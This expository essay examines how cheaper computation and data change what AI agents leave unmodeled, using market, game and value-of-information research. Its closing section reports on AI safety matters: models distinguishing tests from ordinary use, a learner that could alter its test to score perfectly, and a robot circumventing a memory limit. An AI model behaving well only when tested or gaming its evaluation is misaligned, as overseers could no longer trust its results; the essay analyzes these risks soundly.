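An agent with no rivals can also become less accurate when cheaper information appears. Suppose the truck program faces two routes that are equally likely to be faster, and a wrong choice costs $100. Guessing would cost $50 a day on average, so the program pays $15 a day for a perfect traffic report. Then a new report becomes available for $1 a day that is right 90 percent of the time. Using it costs an average of $11 a day, including errors, so the program switches. It saves $4 a day but now takes the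 wrong route one day in ten.

Cheaper information has made the program better off but less accurate. This is consistent with the earlier result that cheaper information shrinks the set of unmodeled matters, because here only the rough report got cheaper. If the price of the perfect report also fell below $11, the program would switch back to it.

### Cheaper computing and more data

Computing costs usually fall as the amount of data grows, but the two changes can have opposite effects. Dugast and Foucault (2021), in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*, study investors who search data for a predictor of a share's value. Each attempt costs money, and an investor stops after finding a good enough predictor.

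A simplified search follows the same logic. Suppose a predictor is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. If each attempt costs $8 and always finds a predictor, it pays to keep searching until one is worth at least $60. If cheaper computing cuts the cost to $2, the searcher should hold out for at least $80. But if irrelevant material also fills the data, so that only one $2 attempt in four finds a predictor, the minimum worth accepting falls back to $60.

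When more data improves the best predictors of a share's value, the investors who find them trade more aggressively and bring the price closer to that value. This leaves less profit for other investors, who may then search less carefully for predictors. In the 2021 version of the model in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*, more data could make prices less informative overall. The published version (2024) concludes that more data always makes prices more informative, even when it leads investors to search less intensively.

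### News for those who want it

The political scientist Markus Prior found a similar divergence among television viewers and internet users in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005). When viewers had only a few channels, many who preferred entertainment watched the evening news because little else was on. Cable television and the internet let them avoid the news and let people who liked it get much more.

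Prior surveyed 2,358 US residents and measured how much they preferred entertainment to news. People who preferred news and people who preferred entertainment differed more in political knowledge and voting when they had more media choice, although political knowledge in the population as a whole had hardly changed. People decide whether to pay for cable or the internet, so comparing those with and without access can't fully separate the effect of choice from other differences between them.

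### What carries over to a single AI agent

In most of these cases, ignorance fell for some matters or some people and rose for others, but the total loss from ignorance can still fall. Suppose an agent loses $100 from not knowing next month's sales and $10 from not knowing sales in five years. If new data changes these losses to $40 and $20, the total falls from $110 to $60 even though the five-year loss doubles. The agent is better off overall, but anyone who relies on its long-range forecasts is worse off.

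An AI agent working alone doesn't have to interpret a share price or outguess other traders, so the shift from studying companies to studying orders doesn't apply to it directly. It might still do less of its own research when other people's conclusions become easier to find. Prior's result depends on a taste for entertainment, which an AI agent may not have. Switching between tasks may also be less of a problem for AI than for an analyst, because a developer can run separate copies of a model on the short-range and long-range forecasts.

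A limited budget can create the same competition between tasks. Suppose an agent has 100 hours of computing a day and spends them all on a long-range forecast, where each hour is worth $2. With new sales data, it can then forecast next week's demand in 40 hours, and that forecast saves $200, or $5 per hour of computing. The agent should make the new forecast and cut the long-range one to 60 hours. If a better algorithm later produces the same short-range forecast in 10 hours, the agent can spend 90 on the long-range one. A daily budget of 140 hours would have avoided the cut.

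The effect therefore depends on whether all information becomes cheaper or only some of it. A general fall in the price of computation works like a larger budget and leaves room for both forecasts. But AI progress has lowered the price of reasoning much faster than the price of storing facts or taking new measurements. An agent on a fixed budget may therefore put more effort into questions it can answer by reasoning about data it already has, and less into questions that require new measurements.

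## Does the world to be modeled grow along with the agent?

An agent can learn more each year and still model a shrinking share of what matters to it, if the number of things that matter grows faster than its knowledge. This is most likely where other agents are also improving and reacting to one another, and least likely in tasks with stable rules, such as heating a building. The stocking example couldn't show this effect because its list of products stayed the same while information got cheaper.

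### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent cannot perceive the full state of the world or represent the best action for every situation. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) had already described agents that interact with "a vastly more complex world".

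*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) summarizes two reasons why agents might not catch up with the world they model, even as computers keep getting bigger. More computing power lets sensors record the world in finer detail, which makes their data harder to simulate. It also adds more complex agents to the world, and these are harder to simulate too.

More data doesn't always give a system more relevant things to model, though. If a shop's stocking program only has to count boxes, a sharper camera above the shelf gives it nothing more to model. The sharper camera might do so if it also shows which fruit is starting to spoil.

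The argument about other agents is harder to dismiss. A program simulating a game of Go against a beginner can treat the beginner's moves as nearly random. To simulate a game against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any person, it has to model a very complicated strategy. In most real situations, the best action depends on what others will do. Few offer a strategy that works whatever others do, as perfect play from a winning position would in Go if a player could compute it.

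### More knowledge, smaller share

Suppose 200 matters affect an agent's results, and the agent models 100 of them. Computation then gets cheaper, and the agent can model 1,000, but the number of relevant matters grows to 4,000. The agent now models ten times as many matters as before, but it has become less attentive in relative terms, because the share it models has fallen from 50 to 25 percent.

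How much this harms the agent depends on how important the new matters are. Suppose the weekly losses originally follow the $100/k² pattern from the stocking example. Suppose also that the agent models the costliest matters first, and that modeling a matter removes its whole loss. The new matters might all be minor, continuing the same pattern down to rank 4,000. Or the world might add 19 equally important matters for each old one, as when a shop opens 19 branches in other towns.

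| | Before | New matters all minor | 19 new branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant matters | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Modeled matters | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Modeled share | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Weekly loss from the rest | $0.50 | $0.07 | $29.63 |

If the new matters are minor, the agent loses less than before, even though it models a smaller share of all matters. If they come from the new branches instead, the loss grows about sixtyfold. The agent also drops half the matters it used to model in the original shop, because it can model only 1,000 in total, or the top 50 in each of 20 shops. It would have kept them if it could obtain any amount of information, with each unit taking the same resources.

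### An agent inside its own world

An agent that is part of the environment it models can't become larger than that environment. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, points out that a fully detailed model of such an environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that such an agent can't store even one complete hypothesis about how the world works, so it can't reason in the usual way, by listing possible worlds and ruling them out.

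In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state this idea mathematically. They consider environments that can run any computer program and in which every part changes by the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so an agent could be a patch of cells whose changes run its program. Lewandowski and colleagues use the Game of Life to prove that such environments exist, and don't suggest building agents in it.

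The local rule makes the agent's disadvantage easy to calculate. A cell's color after one step depends on a block of 3 by 3 cells, and after two steps on a block of 5 by 5. If an agent occupies 100 by 100 cells, its state 20 steps from now depends on a block of 140 by 140, which includes 9,600 cells outside the agent, slightly fewer than its own 10,000. At 50 steps, there are 30,000 outside cells. For every agent, the outside cells eventually outnumber its own, though for an agent ten times as wide this takes about ten times as long, just over 207 steps.

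Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state. Because that size is finite and the environment is infinite, there is always some behavior the agent can't produce. For instance, an agent with a million possible internal states must begin to repeat itself within a million steps if its input never changes.

The result depends on the environment being unbounded. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that in the usual setup, where the agent is outside a bounded environment, the agent can in principle grow until its capacity exceeds the environment's. The proof also doesn't show that what the agent leaves out matters to its goals. Most of an endless grid is too far away to affect the agent for a very long time.

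### A goal that requires continual learning

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior).

An agent that alternates between 0 and 1 has low interactivity, because a short program can produce its future without using its past. An agent that outputs a million coin tosses also has low interactivity, because its past is no help in predicting the rest. But if the agent then repeats the same million tosses, its interactivity is high, because producing the repeat would take a long program from scratch but a very short one given the past. The agent has to store the tosses to repeat them, so its capacity limits its interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues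 prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows roughly in proportion to its capacity.

No program can calculate K in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. One copy of the agent's predictor stays frozen while another updates after every step, and interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the updating copy's. If the frozen copy's squared errors are 9, 9 and 9 and the updating copy's are 9, 4 and 1, interactivity is 27 − 14, or 13.

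An agent that stops updating its predictor scores zero, because the two copies then make the same errors. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent that seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the choice of goal, so it doesn't prove that an agent with another goal, such as running a shop, must keep learning. They also say their claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting is speculative.

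The agent in the experiments had no outside world to learn about. It observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained their interactivity by producing a wave that kept changing. Their scores rose slightly with extra width and a lot with extra depth. Networks with a common nonlinear step that turns negative values into zero produced actions with no predictable structure, and their scores collapsed.

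Most practical networks are nonlinear, so the collapse suggests that more capacity doesn't guarantee continued learning. But the networks tested had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues say that instability in the training method could explain part of the difference.

### Why an agent might keep relearning

An agent with an ordinary goal may still have to keep learning, because it needs different knowledge at different times and can't store all of it. Suppose a dispatching program can store detailed traffic patterns for only 10 of a city's 100 districts, and each month's deliveries go to 10 districts chosen at random. Each month, every delivery district whose patterns the program lacks adds $100 in costs, while learning a new district costs $20.

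If the program always models the same 10 districts, on average only one of them will be among the 10 it needs, and it will lose $900 a month. If it relearns every month, it will replace nine districts on average, at a monthly cost of $180. Either way, it leaves 90 districts unmodeled at any time. With a fixed model, they are the same 90 all year, but a program that relearns will model about 72 of the 100 districts over the year.

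Relearning is worthwhile only if a district costs less than $100 to learn. If cheaper computation cuts the cost from $120 to $20, the program switches from modeling a fixed set of districts to modeling a changing one. The districts it doesn't model then vary from month to month, but there are just as many of them. With enough memory for all 100 districts, the program could stop replacing them, though it would still have to relearn a district whenever the traffic there changed.

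### When everyone's computation gets cheaper

If computation gets cheaper for only one agent, the world around it stays about as complex as before, and the agent can catch up with it. If computation gets cheaper for everyone, the agent's rivals improve too. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied how the advantage of a better model changes as more competitors adopt it. In their game, an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win.

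Suppose weaker agents choose a predictable side 60 percent of the time, and stronger agents detect this and choose the other side 80 percent of the time. The table shows the average result for a population of about 100.

| Stronger agents | On the predictable side | On the other side | Which agents do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | Stronger |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| 40 | 44 | 56 | Weaker |

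If weaker agents choose the predictable side with probability ½ + ε and stronger agents avoid it with probability q, the advantage disappears when the stronger agents' share of the population reaches

2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

In the table, ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, so the threshold is 25 percent. If the stronger agents never made a mistake, it would fall to 17 percent. Better prediction would make the advantage disappear at a lower share, because the stronger agents would act even more alike. An agent can predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do in the same position, but the prediction becomes wrong once all the copies act on it. If the stronger agents could split between the two sides, they would keep a small advantage at any share.

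Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When only one agent used Pro, it had a small and uncertain advantage. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Giving each agent a private random number didn't restore the advantage, partly because the agents seldom based their choices on the number. The reversal also appeared in a control where the shared rule ignored the crowd, so the Pro agents may have lost because of shared habits rather than because they outguessed the others in the same way. The pilot was small and tested only one pair of models.

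Scarcity also matters. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven very small language models forecast demand for a shared resource, and code turned each forecast into a decision to use the resource or hold back. When fewer than about half of the agents could use it at once, simple agents that tossed weighted coins overloaded it least. When more than about 60 percent could use it, varied agents that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. Johnson set the coin-tossers' odds to match the capacity, which gave them some help.

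Mori and Johnson (2026) found in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that stronger models can make group results worse in a similar game. Chong and colleagues object that the study's groups had only three or four agents and that the models differed in their prompts as well as their size.

### Do AI traders make markets harder to predict?

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models how long a pattern in share prices stays profitable once AI systems can find it. Without AI, a pattern's profit halves in about 58 months. With 70 percent of institutions using AI, it halves in 18 months in the model, because investors with similar systems trade on the same pattern and remove it. If a pattern earns $1,000 a month at first, its total profit drops from about $83,000 to $26,000. An investor then has less reason to study any one pattern, but has to replace patterns more often.

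Meng and Chen tested the model on simulations matched to real data, not on observed profits. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, treats faster decay as a plausible but unproven risk.

Prices can also become more accurate as prediction becomes less profitable. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of language model traders increased. These traders had accurate information about the gap between price and true value, so their agreement helped close it.

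The outcome is less certain when different models trade together. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated markets. Results in mixed markets could vary substantially between runs, and price bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents tended to create them. The advanced models adapted their forecasts to the other agents, so someone who had studied each model alone could still predict the market wrongly.

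These studies use games and simulations. They support the claim that agents lose part of the benefit of better prediction when their rivals improve too. They don't measure whether the number of things worth modeling is growing faster than agents' ability to model them.

### Large worlds with short descriptions

A population of agents can be much simpler to model than its size suggests. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents that all ran on the same small language model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of its contacts had shared it. Baumann and Starnini first measured how a single agent responded, using 200 queries for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. From those measurements they could predict how far a post would spread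 through the whole network without querying the model again.

The measurements had to include the number of contacts who had shared a post as well as the fraction. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that treated these two situations as the same were often badly wrong. Baumann and Starnini expected the method to work because the agents had no memory and didn't learn. Agents that adapt to one another, like those in *Machine Spirits*, would be harder to predict this way.

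Regularities make even an endless world easier to model. In the Game of Life, a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, an agent can work out where it will be after four million steps without simulating any of them. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram associates concepts with such "pockets of reducibility", the parts of a complex process that allow shortcuts. But he adds that networks of these pockets can themselves be irreducible, so the only way to learn what they do is to run them step by step.

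Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on one picture of reality. He expects the world to stay big for now but probably get smaller in the long run. One of Jeen's own experiments was a bounded task. A program had three hours to collect data in a simulated building in Athens, then ran the building's heating and cooling for a year, updating its model daily. Emissions were 31 percent lower than with a standard rule-based controller. A program with ten simulated years of practice in the same building cut emissions by only another 2.5 percent.

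In a simulated office block, however, emissions were 23 percent lower under the practiced program than under the program with three hours of data, which also did worse than the rule-based controller. So even a bounded task can leave a lot to learn. Go is an extreme case, with fixed rules and only 361 points on the board but about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. No computer could store the best move for each position, but programs play superbly because good moves follow patterns.

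An agent can also simplify its surroundings so that it has less to model. Suppose uncertainty about one customer's orders costs the shop $100 a week, and the customer would accept a fixed weekly order in return for a $30 discount. If a perfect forecast costs $40, the shop should offer the discount, and the stocking program can stop modeling that customer's demand. If the forecast's price falls to $20, the shop should buy the forecast instead. Cheaper computation can thus give an agent more to model by making modeling cheaper than simplifying its surroundings.

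### Which tasks fit which picture?

How a task responds to cheaper computation depends largely on where its new matters come from.

| Task | Source of new matters | Likely effect of cheaper computation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a building | New equipment, wear | Ignorance shrinks until further knowledge barely helps |
| Stocking a shop | New products, changing tastes | Losses shrink if most additions are minor |
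| Trading shares | Rivals with similar data and models | The patterns worth studying change faster |
| Defending a computer network | Attackers who search for weak points | The modeled share may fall even as knowledge grows |

Network defense differs from the other tasks because leaving something unmodeled can make it matter more. An attacker who finds that a defender never checks an old printer has a reason to break in through it. A shop's customers, by contrast, don't choose what to buy based on which products the stocking program has neglected.

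Many jobs combine both kinds of task. A program that runs a warehouse deals with shelves and forklifts that follow stable rules, and with suppliers whose programs bargain over prices. As computation gets cheaper for everyone, the warehouse program can model the warehouse almost completely, but the suppliers' programs keep changing in response to it and to one another. The behavior of other agents should then make up a growing share of what the warehouse program fails to model.

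## What would stay unmodeled if computation were free?

If computation were free, meaning that an agent could run any calculation instantly and store any result, the agent could work out everything that follows from its data, but it still wouldn't know what the data leave open. It would have no reason to work out facts that can't affect any of its decisions, and in a few situations it would do better not to find something out. An agent inside the world it models could never quite have free computation, but imagining it helps separate ignorance caused by limited computation from ignorance with other causes.

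### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected payoff of a lone agent that maximizes expected utility. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces the result to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

Let a₀ be the action the agent would choose without the information, and let E stand for each report it might receive. After any report, the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that report, which is at least as high as the payoff of a₀ given the same report. Averaging over the possible reports gives

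Σ P(E) × (best expected payoff given E) ≥ Σ P(E) × (expected payoff of a₀ given E).

The right-hand side is the expected payoff of a₀ before any report arrives, so looking is at least as good as not looking. Looking is strictly better if there is some chance of a report that would make a₀ worse than another action.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so this person stays in. Suppose they can first find out for free whether it will rain. If it won't, they go out, which is worth 10 on average, and if it will, they stay in and get 8. Their average payoff rises from 8 to 9.33. They still do worse on windy days, when the information leads them to go out and get 6 instead of 8. The theorem guarantees only that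 the expected gains are at least as large as the expected losses.

The theorem also allows the value of information to be zero. If going out in the sun were worth only 9, this person would stay in whether or not they expected rain, so the theorem would give them no reason either to read the forecast or to skip it.

The proof assumes that the agent interprets its reports correctly. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner says "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Someone who takes these true statements at face value will always think teal has a 50 percent chance. They will accept a bet that wins 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, although it loses a third of a unit on average.

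An agent that knows how the owner chooses what to say can do better. It will realize that "teal or ochre" always means ochre, and it gains a third of a unit on average by refusing the bet in that case. Free computation makes this reasoning easy, but the agent still needs data to learn the owner's habit.

### When an agent does better not to look

Information can do harm when other people react to it. Suppose one farmer harvests 200 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, and the opposite is true for a neighbor. Wet and dry years are equally likely, so the farmers agree in advance to share, and each gets 100 sacks. If a public forecast reveals the weather before they agree, whoever expects the good harvest has no reason to share. Suppose a harvest's worth to a farmer is the square root of the number of sacks. A certain 100 sacks is then worth 10, but an even chance of 200 or none is worth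 only 7.1, the same as a certain 50 sacks, so the forecast harms each farmer as much as losing half of a guaranteed harvest.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows that risk-averse traders would pay to keep news about the next harvest from coming out before they trade. In a numerical example where all traders are alike, one who secretly learns the size of the harvest raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they also speculate on the price change. If everyone learns the news at once, expected utility stays at 9.54, because prices adjust and nobody consumes anything different. Public news does have value if people can still change what they produce, for instance by planting a crop that suits the weather.

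Free computation doesn't remove this exception, and it could make useful ignorance harder to maintain. If anyone could calculate next year's weather from public data, each farmer would suspect that the other had, and they might never agree to share.

A lone agent may also refuse free information if it doesn't maximize expected utility. Buchak (2010) argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that looking for more evidence can be irrational when the possible gains don't make up for the risk of being misled. Buchak's risk-weighted theory of choice gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A 100-ticket lottery devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows the effect of this weighting.

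| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Risky | £1 million | Nothing | £5 million |

Suppose £1 million is worth 1 to the agent and £5 million is worth 2. In a simple version of the risk-weighted rule, the agent starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. The safe option scores 1. The risky option scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or about 0.990, so the agent chooses the safe option.

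Suppose the agent can find out for free whether its ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, the options are identical. If it isn't, the risky option has a 10 in 11 chance of paying £5 million and scores 1.65, so the agent would switch to it. Looking therefore gives the agent the same prospects as the risky option, which it has already rejected, so it prefers not to look.

Imprecise probabilities can have a similar effect. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent that chooses the bet with the best worst case will bet on "yellow or black" rather than "yellow or red", because "yellow or black" wins with a probability of exactly two thirds, while the probability for "yellow or red" could be as low as one third.

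If the agent could first learn whether the ball was yellow, it would switch to betting on red whenever the ball wasn't yellow, because there might be no black balls. It would then win whenever the ball was yellow or red, so its guaranteed chance of winning would fall from two thirds to one third. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld analyzed refusals of this kind in 2008.

In both lotteries, the harm comes from the agent changing its choice after it looks. An agent that could bind itself to its original choice could look safely. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to have such preferences. More computation would sharpen probabilities that were vague only because the agent hadn't finished analyzing its data, but it couldn't determine how many balls in the urn are black.

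Pettigrew notes that the theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Suppose an agent can take either a closed box alone or the box and $1,000 beside it. A highly accurate forecaster has put $1 million in the box only if they expect the agent to take the box alone. An agent that follows this theory takes the box alone, because doing so is evidence that the million is inside. If the agent could look inside first, it would take both, whatever it saw. The forecaster would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent would rather not look.

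### Ignorance that free computation removes

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game in which a player decides whether a large number is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If the number is big enough, most people would take the dollar, because finding the answer would take more than a dollar's worth of effort. If computation were free, the player should always work out the answer.

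Information can take effort to use even when it takes none to obtain. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) models an agent that guesses a hidden fact from a series of imperfect signals and loses a small amount of utility, c, for each signal it absorbs. After enough signals, the next one would improve the guess by less than c, so the agent ignores the rest. An agent that had to absorb them all could end up worse off than one that received fewer. This apparent exception to Good's theorem disappears when c is zero, because the agent can then read everything and disregard whatever doesn't help.

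Free computation can also make some knowledge worthless. In another example from Halpern and Pass, a safe holds a secret worth $1 million, and its combination is a string of 40 zeros and ones. An agent that can try only about a million combinations has roughly a one in a million chance of opening it, so the attempt is worth about $1. Learning the first 20 digits makes success certain, so it is worth almost $1 million. If computation were free, the agent could try every combination and would gain nothing from learning those digits.

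If the safe were an encrypted file, an agent with free computation could try all trillion combinations and would not need the hint. It would not need faster algorithms or other shortcuts either. The agent would therefore stop looking into some things it no longer needed, just as the traveler stopped comparing trains once the fast bus was easy to find.

Free computation wouldn't make the dial on a steel safe turn any faster, so a hint that rules out most of the combinations would keep its value. At one attempt per second, trying every combination would take about 35,000 years, while trying only those left by the hint would take about 12 days.

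### Costs that computation can't cover

Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge of events that time will reveal anyway, such as tomorrow's weather, from the discovery of things that stay hidden until someone investigates, such as the properties of materials or the millionth digit of π. Free computation would supply the digit at once, but it would supply the melting point of a new alloy only if the agent knew enough physics to simulate the alloy accurately. Otherwise, someone would have to make the alloy and heat it.

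The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, shows that no calculation on a set of data can yield more information about the world than the data contain. Suppose a dispatching program must choose between two routes that are equally likely to be faster, using a traffic report that is right nine times in ten. It will still send the truck the wrong way one time in ten, however long it analyzes the report. To do better, it would need another source of information, such as a camera on one of the routes.

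Computation alone often can't reveal facts that other people keep to themselves. Suppose someone picks a number between 1 and 100 and pays an agent $100 for guessing it. With no other information, the agent can expect to win $1, no matter how much it computes. Halpern and Pass point out that seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find the number, so a conversation that provides them is worth $99.

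In a variation on this game, the other person sends the agent the product of two large primes and will reveal the number if the agent can find the two factors. If factoring takes too much computation, the offer is worth almost nothing. With free computation, it is worth the full $99. Many secrets are protected by calculations that are too long to carry out, and free computation would expose them. But it wouldn't expose a seller's lowest acceptable price if the seller had never written it down or given any sign of it.

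Other facts take time to appear. Suppose a new drug causes a serious side effect in one user in 1,000 each year, and nobody knows enough biology to predict it. A one-year trial with 300 people has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one case. With 3,000 people, the chance is 95 percent. If the decision is due in six months, the trial needs 6,000 people for the same chance. If the side effect takes five years to develop, no six-month trial will reveal it, however many people take part.

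Language models can be limited by data rather than computation. A model whose training data end in June can't work out who won an election in November, however long it reasons, but it can answer at once if someone gives it a news report. A document also helps far more than longer reasoning with obscure older facts that the model doesn't learn in training. Free computation would let developers train larger models that store more of those older facts, but even these models couldn't learn the election result before the votes were counted.

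Collecting data can also take long enough to matter in a bounded task. The program that did well at controlling the heating in Jeen's office block had ten years of practice, which a simulator can run through quickly. Without an accurate simulator, a program that needed that much practice would have to spend ten years in a real building.

### How many matters would be worth nothing?

A fact can be very uncertain and still not be worth finding out. Suppose a program has to record the color of a parcel's tag and whether the parcel contains batteries. The tag is equally likely to be red or green, and one parcel in ten contains batteries. An error about the tag costs $1, and an error about the batteries costs $100. Finding out the color removes one bit of uncertainty but saves only 50 cents on average, while finding out about the batteries removes 0.47 bits and saves $10.

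*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. For any fraction, however small, there is a decision problem in which the most informative computation has less than that fraction of the value of the most useful one. If errors about the tag had no consequences, learning its color would have no value for the program, even though the program had no information about the color.

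For an agent with a single narrow job, information about many things could be worth exactly nothing. An agent with wide-ranging goals doesn't know what it will have to decide later, and Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds for such an agent. Information has positive value if it has any chance of changing the agent's choice in any decision it might face. The agent must also learn from the fact that it faces a particular decision. For example, if a stranger offers to sell it a car for very little, the offer is itself evidence about the car.

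Suppose a fact has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting any one decision, independently of the others. An agent that will make 10 decisions has a 1 percent chance of ever needing the fact. The chance is 63 percent for 1,000 decisions and over 99.9 percent for 10,000. Real decisions aren't independent, and the same few facts may matter in most of them. But if the range of possible decisions were broad enough, few facts would be certain to be useless. These might include facts the agent can infer from others, and facts about events too distant to affect the agent or be affected by it.

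Most of the remaining facts would still be worth very little. If the commuter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of someday facing a choice in which knowing the color of the bus would save $100, the color is worth one cent, so it is worth learning for free but not for two cents. When information doesn't improve an organism's choices at all, any cost makes it harmful. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) models the value of such information as −c, where c is the cost of collecting it. Very cheap computation can therefore leave far more unmodeled than free computation would.

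Even if computation were free, an agent wouldn't have to work everything out in advance. If it had stored the data, it could wait until a decision came up and do the calculation then, with the same result. At any given moment, it might have modeled very little of what it could, leaving gaps in its beliefs that it could fill as soon as a fact became useful.

Data are different from computation because an agent often has to record them before it knows whether they will matter. If a shop doesn't record how long its lines are today, later calculation may not recover the figure. Suppose recording it costs one cent a day, or $3.65 a year, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the records will prevent a $1,000 loss. The records are then worth only $1 a year on average, so the shop should do without them. If a year comes when they would have prevented the loss, the shop's stocking program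 will lack the figures it needs, even if it can compute for free.

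## Can developers count on a capable AI staying ignorant of something?

Developers can keep an AI ignorant of specialized facts by removing them from its training data, as long as nobody supplies those facts later. They can't count on an AI staying ignorant of something only because working it out takes too much computation. They also can't assume that a model won't distinguish tests from ordinary use, because even fairly small models do so internally, although nobody set out to teach them to.

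Some safety ideas rely on these kinds of ignorance. For example, a model can't recite the facts needed to make a biological weapon if it doesn't know them, and a system can't behave well only during tests if it can't recognize a test.

### When ignorance is only a matter of cost

Suppose an AI agent would gain 2 cents from a conclusion it could draw from data it already has, but the computation would cost $1. If the cost of reasoning kept falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the computation would become worthwhile in about two years. If the agent also moved to work with ten times the stakes, the computation would become worthwhile within a year at most.

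A developer could delay an agent's learning about something by limiting its computation, but that would also make the agent worse at its main job, and better algorithms would let it learn more with the same computation. Withholding data is a more lasting barrier because computation can't replace missing data.

### Convergent rationality

A developer can also build a limit into a system's design, for instance by restricting which hypotheses it can consider. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) discusses the idea that AI systems tend toward ideal rationality as they become more capable, whatever their original design. If this idea is true, built-in limits may fail unexpectedly.

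Krueger describes a program that learns to label examples as accurately as possible. Some examples are ambiguous, so better predictions alone can't bring its test score to 100 percent. It could reach 100 percent by altering the test so that every example had the same label. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the opportunity. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that they would start to do so with enough capacity and training pressure.

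Krueger doubts the strong version. A system might keep improving itself without ever crossing certain limits, just as someone who keeps adding 1 to a number never reaches infinity. Designers can also make a system short-sighted or give it a flawed model of its environment. But systems sometimes get around a limit by using their surroundings. One reply to Krueger quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated robot whose controller had no memory. OpenAI believed the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms.

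Other replies concern whether the danger depends on a system having goals. Rohin Shah argued that the idea holds only to the extent that people build systems with goals, and that it wouldn't apply to a route planner like Google Maps. Steven Byrnes expected people to build goal-directed systems anyway because they are useful. Krueger answered that even a system with goals might be highly competent and still have a restricted set of hypotheses.

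Donald Hobson thought some flaws would disappear and others would persist. An agent that cares only about the next hour, for example, would build a successor that cares only about the first hour after its own creation. But Hobson knew of no flaw that was safe, useful and stable. Abram Demski objected that even a 1 percent chance that convergent rationality is true would matter, so any safety plan that assumes it is false needs strong arguments.

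The exchange contains almost no experimental evidence. The results on trained models support the narrower claim that systems learn what reduces their errors in training. A built-in limit is therefore less likely to last if it makes the system worse at its job, because training can weaken the limit even if the system never considers removing it.

### An AI that avoids modeling minds

The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, describes a limit on one subject. An AI with an epistemic exclusion would not model some part of reality, or would use only restricted models of it. The main example is an AI that avoids modeling minds in detail, which Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes more fully. ("Genie" is a name for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user.)

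An AI with detailed models of people could manipulate its programmers. If it simulated people closely enough, the simulations might be persons it could harm. An AI without such models could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

Arbital outlines two designs. In one, the AI detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to a set of approved models. In the other, the AI can't improve itself, and human monitors approve each new subject before the AI models it. If the AI proposed one subject a second, the monitors would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

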